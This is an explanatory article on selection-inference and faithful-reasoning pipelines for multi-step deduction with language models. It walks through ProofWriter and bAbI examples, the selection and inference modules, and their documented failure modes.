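# Selection-inference and faithful-reasoning pipelines for deduction with language models

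## Deduction from given premises and why it was split into steps

Selection-inference pipelines are question-answering programs built around a language model, a neural network that continues text. They handle questions whose answers follow from a given set of premises. The program makes two calls to the model for each step of reasoning, instead of asking for the answer outright. The selection call picks a few premises. The inference call receives only those premises and combines them into a single conclusion. The program adds this conclusion to the premises and repeats the two calls until it has an answer. The steps form a trace that a person can read and check.

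Two papers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out the approach. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, May 2022) introduced the two alternating calls, mostly using an off-the-shelf model and a handful of worked examples. A revised version appeared under the same title at ICLR, a machine learning conference (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2023). The follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, August 2022), fine-tuned a model for each job (trained it further on examples of that job) and added two more jobs: deciding when to stop and comparing alternative lines of reasoning.

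### The Harry problem

An appendix to the ICLR version contains a small problem that shows most of what is hard about the task. Here are its premises, with the order changed so that the facts come first:

1. Harry is young.
2. Bob is red.
3. Bob is big.
4. Young people are nice.
5. If someone is round then they are quiet.
6. Red, big people are nice.
7. If someone is nice then they are round.
8. Round, red people are white.
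9. If someone is quiet then they are white.
10. All quiet people are young.
11. If someone is young and red then they are white.

The question is whether the statement "Harry is not quiet" is true.

Statements 1 to 3 are facts, meaning claims about a named individual. The rest are rules, which yield a new fact about anyone who meets their conditions. The eleven statements make up the context, which grows as conclusions are added.

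The proof takes three steps, so the problem has depth three. Harry is young (1) and young people are nice (4), so Harry is nice. Nice people are round (7), so Harry is round. Round people are quiet (5), so Harry is quiet. The statement in the question is therefore false.

The deduction uses only four of the eleven premises. The other seven are distractors, and some of them look relevant. Rules 9 and 10 both mention being quiet, the property in the question, but as a condition, so they help only if we already know that Harry is quiet. Rule 4, which has to be used first, shares no property with the question.

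Working from the known facts towards the question in this way is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from the question instead. To show that Harry is quiet, it tries to show that Harry is round, and so on until it reaches a known fact. Forward chaining needs guidance because the rules also produce conclusions that are irrelevant to the question. Applying them until nothing new follows would also show that Harry is white and that Bob is nice, round, quiet, white and young, so only three of the nine conclusions would matter.

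### Where the problems come from

A program wrote the Harry problem, which belongs to a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) introduced the dataset along with a proof-writing system of the same name. The generation method comes from a slightly earlier paper, *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020).

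The generator first draws a few names and attributes at random from fixed pools. It combines these into at most 16 random facts and at most nine random rules, each with one or two conditions and a single conclusion. Half of the rule bases use animals instead of people and add relations such as "chases" and "likes". A conventional logic program then applies the rules exhaustively and records every conclusion with its proofs. If no conclusion reaches the target depth, the generator discards the rule base and draws another. Otherwise it picks questions from the conclusions at each depth, from their negations, and from statements that have no proof. Templates turn the result into English. There are three templates for rules, and the Harry problem contains all of them: "If someone is...", "All quiet people are..." and "Young people are...".

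This has two advantages. The content is arbitrary (being round does not make people quiet in real life), so a model cannot simply recall the answer from its training text. Every provable conclusion also comes with a reference proof, so researchers can check a model's steps as well as its answer. The drawbacks are very uniform language and a narrow logic. Clark and colleagues point out that their rules allow only one variable, so the rules cannot express even a definition of "grandfather".

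Clark and colleagues label a question with the depth of its shallowest proof tree, while Creswell and colleagues describe depth as the number of reasoning steps required. The two counts agree for a single chain like Harry's, but a proof that branches can need more steps than the depth of its tree.

The dataset comes in two versions, which differ in how they treat statements that the premises neither prove nor disprove, such as "Harry is red". Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that can't be proved is false, so Harry is not red, while under the open-world assumption the answer is "Unknown". The open-world version also allows negative facts and rules with negative conclusions, such as "If something is big then it is not kind", which the closed-world version does not need.

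Both DeepMind papers used the open-world version and removed the "Unknown" questions, because a step-by-step reasoner needs a conclusion to work towards. In the closed world, a false statement has no proof, and the only way to establish that it is false is to derive everything derivable and find that the statement is missing. In the open world, a false statement has a proof that ends in its negation, just as Harry's ends in "Harry is quiet". "Unknown" questions, like false ones in the closed world, have no proof. Creswell and Shanahan also needed reference proofs to train their modules. The choice is reasonable, but because every remaining question has a definite answer, the benchmark does not test whether a pipeline can recognise premises that leave a question open.

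The second source of test problems is bAbI, a set of 20 tasks from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), generated mostly from a simulated world in which characters move between rooms and carry objects. *Selection-Inference* uses five of them. Three ask where someone or something is and need one, two and three supporting facts respectively. The fourth tests deduction (sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep, so what is Gertrude afraid of?), and the fifth tests induction (Lily is a swan and is white, and Greg is a swan, so what colour is Greg?).

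### Answering in one call

A simple way to give a language model the Harry problem is to show it a few solved problems, each with a context, a question and an answer, followed by the new context and question. The model then produces "true" or "false". Any reasoning has to happen inside the network before it produces that word, and none of it appears in the output.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the intermediate steps in each solved example, and the model then wrote its own steps before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, this chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Smaller models wrote fluent chains that made no sense, and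 did worse than with plain prompting.

A chain of thought is still one continuous generation. The model writes each line with the whole context, the question and all its earlier lines as input, and nothing requires a line to be based on the premises. Creswell and colleagues give an example from the bAbI induction task. The context included the facts that Greg is a white frog and Brian is a green rhino. Asked for the colour of Julius, another frog, the model wrote an argument in the right format but invented the premise that Brian was a frog, and so concluded that Julius was green.

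Creswell and colleagues write that chains of thought are "often wrong even when the final answer is correct", citing the appendices of the chain-of-thought paper. That source does not really support "often". In it, Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led a 137-billion-parameter model to correct answers on GSM8K, and found 48 of them sound. The worry is better founded for true-or-false deduction, where a guess is right half the time, than for problems with numerical answers, where a guess is rarely right.

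There was already some evidence that a model generating an answer and a proof together can get the answer right but the proof wrong. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to produce an answer and a complete proof in one pass, using open-world problems up to depth three, and tested it at depth five. It answered 93.7% of the questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1%. The answer comes before the proof in their format, so this is not quite a chain of thought.

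### The evaluation behind the split

*Selection-Inference* opens with a survey of how well language models handled logic at the time. Creswell and colleagues tested models from DeepMind's Gopher family, with up to 280 billion parameters, giving them five solved examples per problem and no further training. The tasks, 50 in the preprint and 46 in the ICLR version, came from six sources, including bAbI and ProofWriter.

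The models did well at simple entailment, where one conclusion follows from one or two statements, and they also handled negation in tightly formalised tasks. They did worse when questions needed more steps, mixed irrelevant facts with relevant ones, or required them to recall the facts from memory. Over the 38 multiple-choice tasks, the 280-billion-parameter model averaged only 13.6 points above chance. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but size improved results much less on logic than on a comparison set of 56 other language tasks.

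One set of figures in the appendix supports a selection step better than the headline number does. On 2WikiMultiHop, whose questions require combining facts about two or more entities, such as when a person's father died, the models averaged about 14% with the question alone. The average fell to 1.5% when the researchers added Wikipedia paragraphs that contained the needed facts among others, and rose to 35.6% when they supplied only the relevant facts. Some of that difference may come from format, because the relevant facts were terse database entries and the paragraphs were long prose. Still, the improvement is large enough to be a good argument for removing irrelevant text.

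These are 2022 results for 2022 models, and they measure answers given in one call, without written reasoning. So they are evidence that direct answering failed, and leave open how well chains of thought would have done on the same 46 tasks. (*Selection-Inference* compares the two on ten of them.)

Neural networks had already learned this kind of logic. Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on tens of thousands of generated questions, and it labelled new ones true or false in a single pass with 99% accuracy. When trained on problems up to depth three, it still scored 97.6% at depth five. Accuracy on generated rule bases was therefore nearly a solved problem for a model trained only on them. Researchers still lacked a way to get good answers from a general model with a few examples, and a way to get an argument along with the answer.

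### Earlier systems that took one step at a time

Two earlier systems had broken deduction into separate calls. The first is the iterative version of ProofWriter. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to derive one new conclusion from a context by applying a single rule, and to list the premises it used. The program adds the conclusion to the context and calls the model again, until the model returns "None". It then searches the accumulated conclusions for the statement in the question or its negation. On the Harry problem, it would derive all nine conclusions, including Bob's, before checking the statement about Harry.

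The iterative system did much better on deep problems. After training on problems no deeper than three, it produced correct proofs for 86.4% of open-world questions at depth five, compared with 35.1% for the one-pass model. However, Tafjord and colleagues call it "inefficient and unguided", and they note that the growing context can exceed the model's input limit. The system also needs a statement to look up at the end, so it can determine whether Harry is quiet but cannot answer "What colour is Greg?".

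Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, added a scoring function to direct the search. Their system keeps a queue of pairs of statements ranked by this function, takes the best pair, and has a model write what follows from it. Each new conclusion adds new pairs to the queue. The model that writes the conclusions never receives the goal. A separate model checks whether any conclusion so far entails the goal, and the search stops after 20 steps if none does.

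The prover was tested on EntailmentBank, a collection of school science facts arranged into proof trees. Human annotators judged 82% of its steps valid, compared with 65% for a model of the same size that wrote the whole tree at once. However, with distractors present, it reached only about 53% of the goals that did follow from the premises.

Creswell and Shanahan describe this as exhaustive search over all pairs, which seems a little harsh, since the best version ranks pairs with a learned score that takes the goal into account. Their other criticism, that pairs are awkward for rules with two conditions, is stronger. Concluding that Bob is nice requires three statements, rule 6 and both facts about Bob, so a system restricted to pairs must first derive an intermediate conclusion such as "if Bob is big then Bob is nice".

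Compared with these two systems, the DeepMind split looks more like a better division of the work than a new idea. Earlier systems had already kept the goal away from the model that draws conclusions, and had already used the goal to decide what to combine. The new part was to have a language model choose the premises, given the question and the whole context, and to let it pick more than two statements at once. This removes the need to enumerate conclusions or pairs of statements. It also removes the need for a statement to prove, so the same loop can handle open questions. Because selection and inference are both ordinary language tasks, a general model can attempt them from five examples, whereas both earlier systems needed training.

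### The four modules

The complete pipeline of August 2022 has four parts, each a call to a language model. The parts differ mainly in the input they receive.

| Module | Receives | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | The question and the context | The statements to use in this step |
| Inference | The selection and nothing else | One conclusion |
| Halter | The latest inference, the question and any answer options | An answer, or "Unknown" |
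| Value function | The context, the question and the trace so far | A score for how likely the latest step is to be correct |

On the Harry problem, the selection module should pick statements 4 and 1. The inference module, which is not given the question, should return "Harry is nice". This does not settle the question, so the halter should return "Unknown" and the program runs another step. After the third step the latest inference is "Harry is quiet", and the halter can answer "False". When the selection module proposes several candidate steps, some about Harry and some about Bob, the program scores them with the value function, keeps the best few partial traces and extends those, a procedure known as beam search.

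The May 2022 version had only the first two modules. It ran for a preset number of steps, then took the answer from what it had inferred. For the later version, Creswell and Shanahan fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, training each module separately on data taken from the reference proofs. They never trained the assembled pipeline to produce correct final answers.

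## Choosing the premises for the next step

In each step, selection is harder than inference. Creswell and colleagues examined their pipeline's output and found that the selection module tended to be the main point of failure.

The selection step has two versions. The prompted version uses a frozen model with a few worked examples in its prompt. The program uses this model to compute how probable each statement is as the next part of the selection, and takes the most probable one. The fine-tuned version is trained on reference proofs and writes the numbers of the statements to use.

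In both versions, a selection consists of one statement, the words "We know that", one or more further statements, and the word "Therefore", which cues the inference module. On ProofWriter problems, the first statement is a rule and the others are facts that should meet its conditions. The first selection in the Harry example is "Young people are nice. We know that Harry is young. Therefore,".

### Scoring the statements

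The frozen model's prompt consists of five worked examples, each with a context, a question and the correct selection, followed by the new context and question. For problems that need several steps, some examples show a selection that leads only to an intermediate conclusion and others show one that answers the question, because the module has to handle both.

The simplest approach is to let the model write the selection itself. Creswell and colleagues tried this, and the model often made up facts. The inference module cannot catch these mistakes because it receives only the selection.

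They therefore stopped the model from writing and used only its probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a program can also use it to work out how probable a given text is. The program takes each statement *x* in the context, puts it where the next part of the selection should go, and adds up the logarithms of its token probabilities:

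score(*x*) = log *p*(*x*₁ | *z*) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *z*, *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *z*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens of the statement, and *z* is everything before them: the worked examples, the context, the question and any part of the selection already chosen. The sum is the log-probability that the model would write exactly this statement, so the highest score goes to the statement in the context that the model was most likely to write. The program adds that statement to the selection and repeats the procedure with the longer *z*.

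The table below shows the first step of the Harry problem. The scores are illustrative, and five of the eleven statements are omitted to save space.

| Candidate | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young people are nice (4) | **−1.1** | −6.0 | −7.1 |
| If someone is round then they are quiet (5) | −1.6 | −6.5 | −7.4 |
| If someone is nice then they are round (7) | −1.9 | −6.2 | −7.0 |
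| Harry is young (1) | −3.0 | **−0.2** | −5.1 |
| Bob is big (3) | −5.3 | −2.6 | −4.0 |
| Bob is red (2) | −5.2 | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| "Therefore" (stop) | – | – | **−0.1** |

Rule 5 comes a close second in the first column because its conclusion is the property in the question. It would be the wrong choice because Harry has not yet been shown to be round.

If the program offers the stop option only at the third pick, this step takes 11 + 11 + 12 = 34 scorings. The context grows by one statement per step, so the second and third steps take 37 and 40, and the whole proof takes 111. An exhaustive comparison would need far more, because the first step alone has 220 possible sets of two or three statements. A rule base of the maximum size, with 16 facts and nine rules, has 2,600.

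Picking statements one at a time has a drawback. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which presents a rival system that reasons backwards from the question, points out that this method has no way to repair a wrong first pick. In its example, the goal is to show that Anne is white. Five rules conclude that someone is white, and one of them is about cold, red people. Anne is cold but not known to be red, so if the program picks that rule first, no choice of facts can complete it. The example is easier than the paper suggests. The paper presents the rule about cold, round people as the one to find, but Anne is also kind, green and big, so the rules about kind, green people and big, green people work too. A bad pick uses up a step, but it doesn't have to ruin the trace, because the next step begins a new selection.

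The scoring also takes time. In the ICLR version, Creswell and colleagues argue that their pipeline can be at least as efficient as a chain of thought, because a model can score all the tokens of a text in parallel but has to write them one by one. They count the tokens of a single selection, but the program has to score every candidate in the context. In the appendix, they describe the fine-tuned alternative as "much faster".

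The sum is also biased towards short statements, since every extra token lowers it. If each word is one token with a probability of 0.9, "Young people are nice" scores −0.42 and "If someone is young and red then they are white" scores −1.05, although their words are equally predictable. In ProofWriter this could favour one template over another. "Nice people are round" would have an advantage over "If someone is nice then they are round", which means the same thing.

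The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. Creswell and colleagues tested this on their multiple-choice tasks, where average accuracy was 67.9% with the correction and 68.3% without it, so they left it out. This is only indirect evidence, since the model was choosing among answer options rather than premises. But the bias is probably modest for selection too, because the model has the whole context in its input and should be nearly certain of the rest of a statement after its first few words.

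### A real premise can still be the wrong one

Scoring guarantees that every selected statement comes from the context, but the statement may be useless or misleading. In *Selection-Inference*, two authors checked the selections by hand on 50 problems from each of the five bAbI tasks, for both the prompted pipeline and a chain of thought. The table gives the share of problems on which they judged the selection logically valid.

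| bAbI task | Prompted pipeline | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One supporting fact | 100% | 100% |
| Two supporting facts | 24% | 12% |
| Three supporting facts | 12% | 4% |
| Deduction | 100% | 68% |
| Induction | 62% | 52% |

The raters could accept a chain of thought's premises as valid even where the model had made them up, so the pipeline's ban on invented premises does not fully explain its lead. However, the raters had also designed the pipeline, which weakens this evidence. The selection module mostly chose badly when it had to find two or three supporting facts, and these low scores are perhaps more informative than the lead.

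An example prompt in the appendix contains a selection of this kind. John moves to the bathroom, travels to the office, picks up a football there and returns to the bathroom. The question is where the football is. The selection combines the pick-up with John's first visit to the bathroom, before he had the football. The conclusion that the football is in the bathroom is still true, so checking only the answer would miss the error.

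### How many premises to take

The algorithm in the ICLR version selects a fixed number of statements. This doesn't suit ProofWriter, where some rules have one condition and others have two. "Young people are nice" needs one fact about Harry, but "Red, big people are nice" needs two facts about Bob. Selecting too few statements gives the inference module a rule with only half of its conditions met, while selecting too many adds a fact unrelated to the rule.

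Creswell and colleagues found it hard to teach the model how many facts to select through worked examples alone, since it has to learn several patterns and when each applies. They tried several solutions. In the one they describe, the program adds "Therefore" to the list of candidates, and the selection ends when that option scores highest. A summed score should favour stopping early, because the stop option is shorter than most facts. They also capped the selection at two facts. This works because the dataset's generator never writes a rule with more than two conditions, so the cap builds knowledge of the dataset into the program.

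The fine-tuned version needs neither the stop option nor the cap because it learns from the reference proofs how many statements to write for each rule. It can still choose the wrong statements. Creswell and Shanahan print a trace with the rule that anyone red and kind is smart. The module supported it with "Gary is kind and Gary is kind", which has the right number of facts but leaves out that Gary is red, which takes several steps to show in the reference proof.

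Another kind of error is mixing up individuals. One rule requires the same individual to like both the mouse and the rabbit, but the module selected the facts that the squirrel likes the mouse and that the mouse likes the rabbit. Three of the ten ProofWriter traces that scored highest under the learned value function contain a selection like this, though all three reached the correct answer.

### Writing labels instead of statements

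For the fine-tuned version, the program puts a label ("sent 0", "sent 1" and so on) in front of every statement in the context. The model then writes labels instead of sentences. Tafjord and colleagues had already used such labels to identify premises in ProofWriter's proofs.

One training pair has a context of three rules and three facts:

- Rules: rough things visit the lion (sent 0), nice things visit the lion (sent 5), and the lion is nice if something visits the cow and the cow visits the lion (sent 4).
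- Facts: the cow visits the lion (sent 1), the lion visits the cow (sent 2), and the cow is rough (sent 3).

(The wording of the rules is simplified here.) The question is whether the lion visits the lion. The model learns to produce the target text "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1", followed by "Therefore" and the conclusion that the lion is nice.

This is the first step of a two-step proof. For the second step, the researchers add "the lion is nice" to the context, and the new target combines that statement with sent 5. Each step of each reference proof gives one training pair in this way. A model could easily waste a step by selecting sent 0 and sent 3, which together show that the cow visits the lion, because sent 1 already states this.

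The target includes the conclusion, even though drawing conclusions is the inference module's job and the selection model has access to the question. The program therefore discards the conclusion. According to Creswell and Shanahan, it extracts only the labels from the model's output, puts them into the standard sentence pattern, and replaces each label with the statement it stands for. The inference module then receives the complete statements without labels.

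A model that can only select statements by label cannot add or reword a premise. Scoring gives the same protection, but labels need only one short generation per step. The Harry problem takes three generations with labels, compared with 111 scorings. The main disadvantage of labels is that the model needs training data, and nobody has written out the steps for most questions that people want answered.

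The protection also depends on the model writing its labels in the expected form. If a label is missing or garbled, the program has nothing to look up, and any text it passes on may not come from the context. Creswell and Shanahan found made-up facts in about 1% of their pipeline's answers to one set of science questions. They think the selection model had probably produced output with the wrong syntax, and they note that a program could filter out such cases. A stricter program would then run the model again. Scoring avoids the problem because the program copies the winning statement straight from the context.

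Neither method protects against a false statement already in the context. Earlier inferences become part of the context, so the module can select a wrong one as easily as a correct one.

### Why early steps are hard

Creswell and colleagues trained the selection model for 40,000 training steps with 16 examples in each, which took 50 hours on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. They then tested it on single reasoning steps, counting a selection as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Accuracy was above 80% at most depths, but it was clearly higher on problems that needed few reasoning steps than on those that needed many. They identify the early selections in deep problems as hard because these require planning.

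The Harry problem shows why. At the last step, the context includes "Harry is round", and the module needs a rule about being quiet. A model can find rule 5 by matching words, because the rule concludes that someone is quiet and has a condition that Harry meets. At the first step, matching words does not lead to rule 4. The module has to trace the whole chain back from the question to see that the rule is useful.

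This is a real limit of the design. The pipeline splits the drawing of conclusions into small steps, but it leaves the planning inside a single call. The first selection in a five-step problem may require the model to work out most of the proof internally, which is the kind of hidden multi-step reasoning that the split was meant to avoid. (Some later selectors look ahead explicitly.)

Even with 80% accuracy per step, a module would get five steps in a row right only about a third of the time, assuming each step is independent. However, exact matching is a strict test. When a problem has several proofs, as in Anne's case, it counts a valid selection as wrong if the reference proof uses a different one.

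Kazemi and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result with their own version of the prompted pipeline, which used PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. They ran it on the five-step problems in PrOntoQA, another generated set of deduction problems. When the pipeline failed to prove a provable statement, its later inferences were less often part of the reference proof than its earlier ones. They attribute this decline to the context, which grows with every inference and leaves the module with more statements to search.

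This is probably not the main cause, because the context has only four more statements at the fifth step than at the first. A more likely cause is that when the pipeline misses an early conclusion, it can't complete any later step that depends on it. Later steps would then fail more often in complete runs even if the early choices were harder, so the result is compatible with what Creswell and colleagues found when they tested single steps with all the earlier conclusions supplied.

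### Selecting the same premises twice

*Selection-Inference* includes a failed trace from the fine-tuned pipeline on a three-step problem about a lion. The statement in question is "The lion does not visit the mouse". The context contains the fact that the lion visits the bear, and these three rules among others:

- If something visits the bear then it chases the mouse.
- If something chases the mouse then it is green.
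- If something is green then it visits the mouse.

The rules, applied in this order, prove that the lion visits the mouse, so the statement is false. The pipeline correctly selected the first rule and inferred that the lion chases the mouse, then selected the second rule and inferred that the lion is green. At the third step it should have combined this new fact with the third rule, but it repeated its previous selection word for word and inferred again that the lion is green. This used up its budget of three steps before it reached its goal.

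The module can repeat the inference because the program leaves the rule and fact from the second step in the context alongside the new conclusion. Creswell and colleagues note that the pipeline might still have recovered with more steps. However, a repeated inference adds no information, so the module selects from essentially the same statements as before. If the program always takes the highest-scoring selection, it will probably make the same selection again. Sampling the selections makes recovery more likely because the module may pick something different. In the prompted pipeline, extra steps helped less on depth-two problems than on depth-one problems, which Creswell and colleagues attribute to too little variation among the selections.

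The version that Kazemi and colleagues built often repeated inferences. They examined five-step ProofWriter problems that had a proof but for which the pipeline returned "Unknown". All five inferences were different in only 29% of these cases. In 7% the pipeline drew the same conclusion five times, and in another 10% it drew only two distinct conclusions. These figures cover only failures, so repetition may be less common across all problems.

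The training data is part of the reason the fine-tuned version repeats steps. Creswell and Shanahan point out that ProofWriter's reference proofs often contain repeated steps. In Gary's reference proof, for example, the step showing that Gary is rough appears twice, because two later steps depend on it. A model trained on such proofs learns that repeating a step is sometimes correct. In the trace that their value function scored highest, the module selected the same rule and fact three times in a row. The trace still reached the right answer, in five steps instead of three, because the program allowed more steps than the shortest proof needed.

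A program could prevent much of this by discarding any inference that is already in the context and asking for a different selection. This is safe because, in this kind of logic, repeating a fact never makes anything new provable. Kazemi and colleagues included a similar check in their backward-chaining system, which abandons a line of reasoning when it reaches a goal it is already trying to prove.

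## Drawing one conclusion and adding it to the context

The inference module receives a selection and writes a sentence that should follow from it. It does not receive the question, the unselected statements or the earlier steps. In the first step of the Harry problem, its whole input is "Young people are nice. We know that Harry is young. Therefore," and the correct output is "Harry is nice".

Creswell and Shanahan withhold the question to stop the model from "cheating", which means writing the answer the question suggests whether or not the premises support it. They saw this in EntailmentWriter, the proof-writing model that came with EntailmentBank, which receives the question as part of its input. One question was whether the cat sees the cat. EntailmentWriter selected the rule that the cat is nice if something sees the cat and the cat needs the cow. It added the facts that the cat is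 young and needs the cow, and concluded that the cat sees the cat. The rule cannot prove this, because it is one of the rule's conditions, but it exactly matches the statement in the question. A model without the question has no information about which conclusion would answer it.

The model sees only the selected statements when it draws a conclusion, so each conclusion depends only on them and on whatever the model remembers from its training. This is central to what the two papers mean by faithful reasoning. A reader can see everything from the context that the conclusion used by reading two or three sentences.

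### The prompt and the training pair

In the prompted pipeline, the frozen model's prompt starts with a few worked examples of single steps, such as "Nice people are quiet. We know that Dave is nice. Therefore, Dave is quiet." The program then adds the new selection, followed by "Therefore,", and the model continues the text.

The program keeps only the first sentence of the continuation, cutting the output at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark, semicolon or line break. Without this cut, a frozen model would tend to continue the prompt's pattern and invent more examples.

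A conclusion is usually a new sentence, so the program has no list of candidates to score, and the model can write freely. The inference module is therefore the only place where new text is supposed to enter the context.

For the fine-tuned pipeline, each step of a reference proof supplies a training pair for inference as well as one for selection. The pair for the lion example in the previous section is:

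- Input: the rule that the lion is nice if something visits the cow and the cow visits the lion, then "We know that", the facts that the lion visits the cow and the cow visits the lion, and "Therefore".
- Target: "the lion is nice".

### The loop

Let *q* be the question and *C*ₜ the context before step *t*. One pass through the loop then consists of three operations:

*s*ₜ = Select(*q*, *C*ₜ)

*i*ₜ = Infer(*s*ₜ)

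*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ ∪ {*i*ₜ}

The first line picks the selection, the second draws the inference and the third adds the inference to the context. The fine-tuned pipeline of Creswell and colleagues solved the Harry problem in three passes:

| Step | Selected rule | Selected fact | Inference | Number in the context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Young people are nice (4) | Harry is young (1) | Harry is nice | 12 |
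| 2 | If someone is nice then they are round (7) | Harry is nice (12) | Harry is round | 13 |
| 3 | If someone is round then they are quiet (5) | Harry is round (13) | Harry is quiet | 14 |

The last inference contradicts "Harry is not quiet", so the answer is "false". From earlier steps, the inference module receives only the conclusions that the selection module picks. Its input does not distinguish "Harry is nice", which the pipeline inferred, from "Harry is young", which was in the context from the start.

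### When the missing premises matter

Hiding the other premises does not affect the validity of a deduction, because a conclusion that follows from two statements still follows when more are added. This holds even for negative conditions in the open-world version of ProofWriter, where a rule about things that are not rough applies only when the context states or implies that something is not rough.

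In induction, unlike deduction, facts left out of the selection can undermine the conclusion. In one bAbI problem, Bernhard and Brian are white rhinos, Greg is a green rhino, and the question is what colour Julius, a fourth rhino, is. The prompted pipeline selected the facts about Julius and Greg and inferred that Julius is green. Two of the three rhinos of known colour are white, but the inference module received only the green one. Creswell and colleagues reasonably present this trace as a strength because it reveals which animal the answer rests on, but a reader has to go back to the context to learn what the selection left out.

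The bAbI problems about moving objects have a similar weakness. In one worked example, Daniel picks up an apple and later goes to the bedroom, and the conclusion is that the apple is in the bedroom. This holds only if Daniel didn't then drop the apple or carry it elsewhere, which the inference module cannot check.

### Accuracy on valid selections

Inference was easy to learn on ProofWriter. The inference module in Creswell and colleagues' fine-tuned pipeline passed 99% test accuracy after 300 training steps (4,800 examples), compared with 40,000 steps for the selection module. Creswell and colleagues had expected this because their survey had found that language models were good at single-step entailment before fine-tuning.

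Creswell and Shanahan report 100% inference accuracy on problems of depth one, two and three, and 99.9% at depth five. They counted an inference as correct only if it matched the reference word for word, ignoring capitalization. This is a reasonable test on ProofWriter, where the templates leave little room for paraphrase.

EntailmentBank's science sentences allow many wordings of the same conclusion, so exact matching would not work, and the module's inferences were scored with two measures of similarity instead. ROUGE-L scores two sentences from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, and the module averaged 0.69. BLEURT is a trained model that scores how close two sentences are in meaning. With a threshold of 0.28, which the creators of EntailmentBank had also used, 64% of the inferences counted as correct.

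The ROUGE-L figure is hard to interpret because a false statement can score nearly as well as a true one. In one problem, the module wrote "an ice cube is in solid state", which means the same as the reference, "an ice cube is solid in its physical state", and scores about 0.75. In another, the module concluded that "a complete revolution of the sun around the earth takes one solar year". This is false, but it scores about 0.67 against the correct answer, which has the earth going around the sun.

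In a random sample of traces in the appendix to *Selection-Inference*, all seven one-step problems end in a sound conclusion, although one conclusion only joins its two premises with "and". The seven two-step problems are more mixed. Their traces include the claims that the sun goes around the earth and that the moon's gravitational pull is "closer to the earth" than the sun's.

Creswell and Shanahan measured all of these accuracies with valid selections, meaning selections from which the reference conclusion follows. In a complete run, the inference module has to work with whatever the selection module picks.

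### Erin is green and rough

*Selection-Inference* contains a trace that shows what can happen when the selection is not valid. The question is whether Erin is not quiet. According to the context, Erin is green, rough and blue. Three of the rules matter here:

- Rough things are white.
- Erin is white if Erin is both smart and rough.
- Anything that is both blue and white is not quiet.

The fine-tuned pipeline selected the second rule and supported it with the facts that Erin is green and rough. The rule requires Erin to be smart, but the context does not include that fact. The inference module still concluded that Erin is white. In the next step, the pipeline combined this conclusion with the fact that Erin is blue and correctly inferred that Erin is not quiet.

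Erin is white because rough things are white, so the intermediate conclusion and the answer are both true, but only by luck. If we deleted "Rough things are white" from the context, the same selection would give the inference module the same input, and it would presumably write the same conclusion even though nothing in the context supported it. Creswell and colleagues include the trace among their examples without pointing out the error.

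The science problems contain a similar step. The module took the statements that sunlight is a kind of solar radiation and that ultraviolet light causes sunburn, and concluded that ultraviolet light is a kind of solar radiation that causes sunburn. The statement connecting these two, that sunlight contains ultraviolet light, was in the context but had not been selected.

The hand-checked bAbI traces from the prompted pipeline also suggest that bad selections lead to bad inferences. The raters accepted 149 of the 250 selections and 140 of the 250 inferences. A useless selection can still support a sound inference, so the raters could have accepted many more inferences than selections. However, they may have found it hard to judge the two separately. On problems with three supporting facts, six of the 50 selections were valid but only one inference was correct, so the inference module sometimes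 failed on good selections too.

### Copying the conclusion of a rule

The Erin step is easier to understand if we consider what the module has to learn. Suppose a selection contains a rule with two conditions. The module can produce the right output by checking both conditions against the facts and then writing the rule's conclusion. A shortcut is to copy the conclusion without checking either condition, replacing "it" or "they" with a name from the facts.

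The facts in the training pairs always satisfy the rule, so training never penalises a model for applying the rule without checking its conditions. The test selections also come from reference proofs, so a model could score 99.9% whether it checks every condition or none.

Another printed example fits the shortcut well. To make examples of bad steps for training the value function, Creswell and Shanahan replaced a selected statement with a random one from the context and ran the inference module on the result. One selection contained the rule that nice, cold people are rough and the fact that the bald eagle is nice, but the fact that the eagle is cold had been replaced with a second rule, "If someone is nice and not cold then they are not round". The module concluded that the bald eagle is not round, although the selection didn't include the required fact that the eagle is not cold, and the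 previous step had inferred that it is cold. The module seems to have copied the end of the second rule and made the eagle its subject.

These few traces do not show how often the module ignores conditions. One could easily measure this by removing one required fact from each test selection and counting how often the module still writes the rule's conclusion, but neither paper reports such a test.

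Newer work makes the explanation more plausible. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the logical part of a written deduction, such as choosing the rule, to particular attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens. It reports that a model can keep the format of a deduction when its logic fails, although some of the models tested often lost the format as well. So a well-formed "therefore" sentence is weak evidence that the model has checked the premises.

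One remedy would be to train the module on invalid selections with the target "nothing follows", much like the "None" output of the iterative ProofWriter system. Creswell and Shanahan could have used their corrupted steps for this, but they used them to train the value function to spot mistakes afterwards. The value function still gave some invalid steps very high scores.

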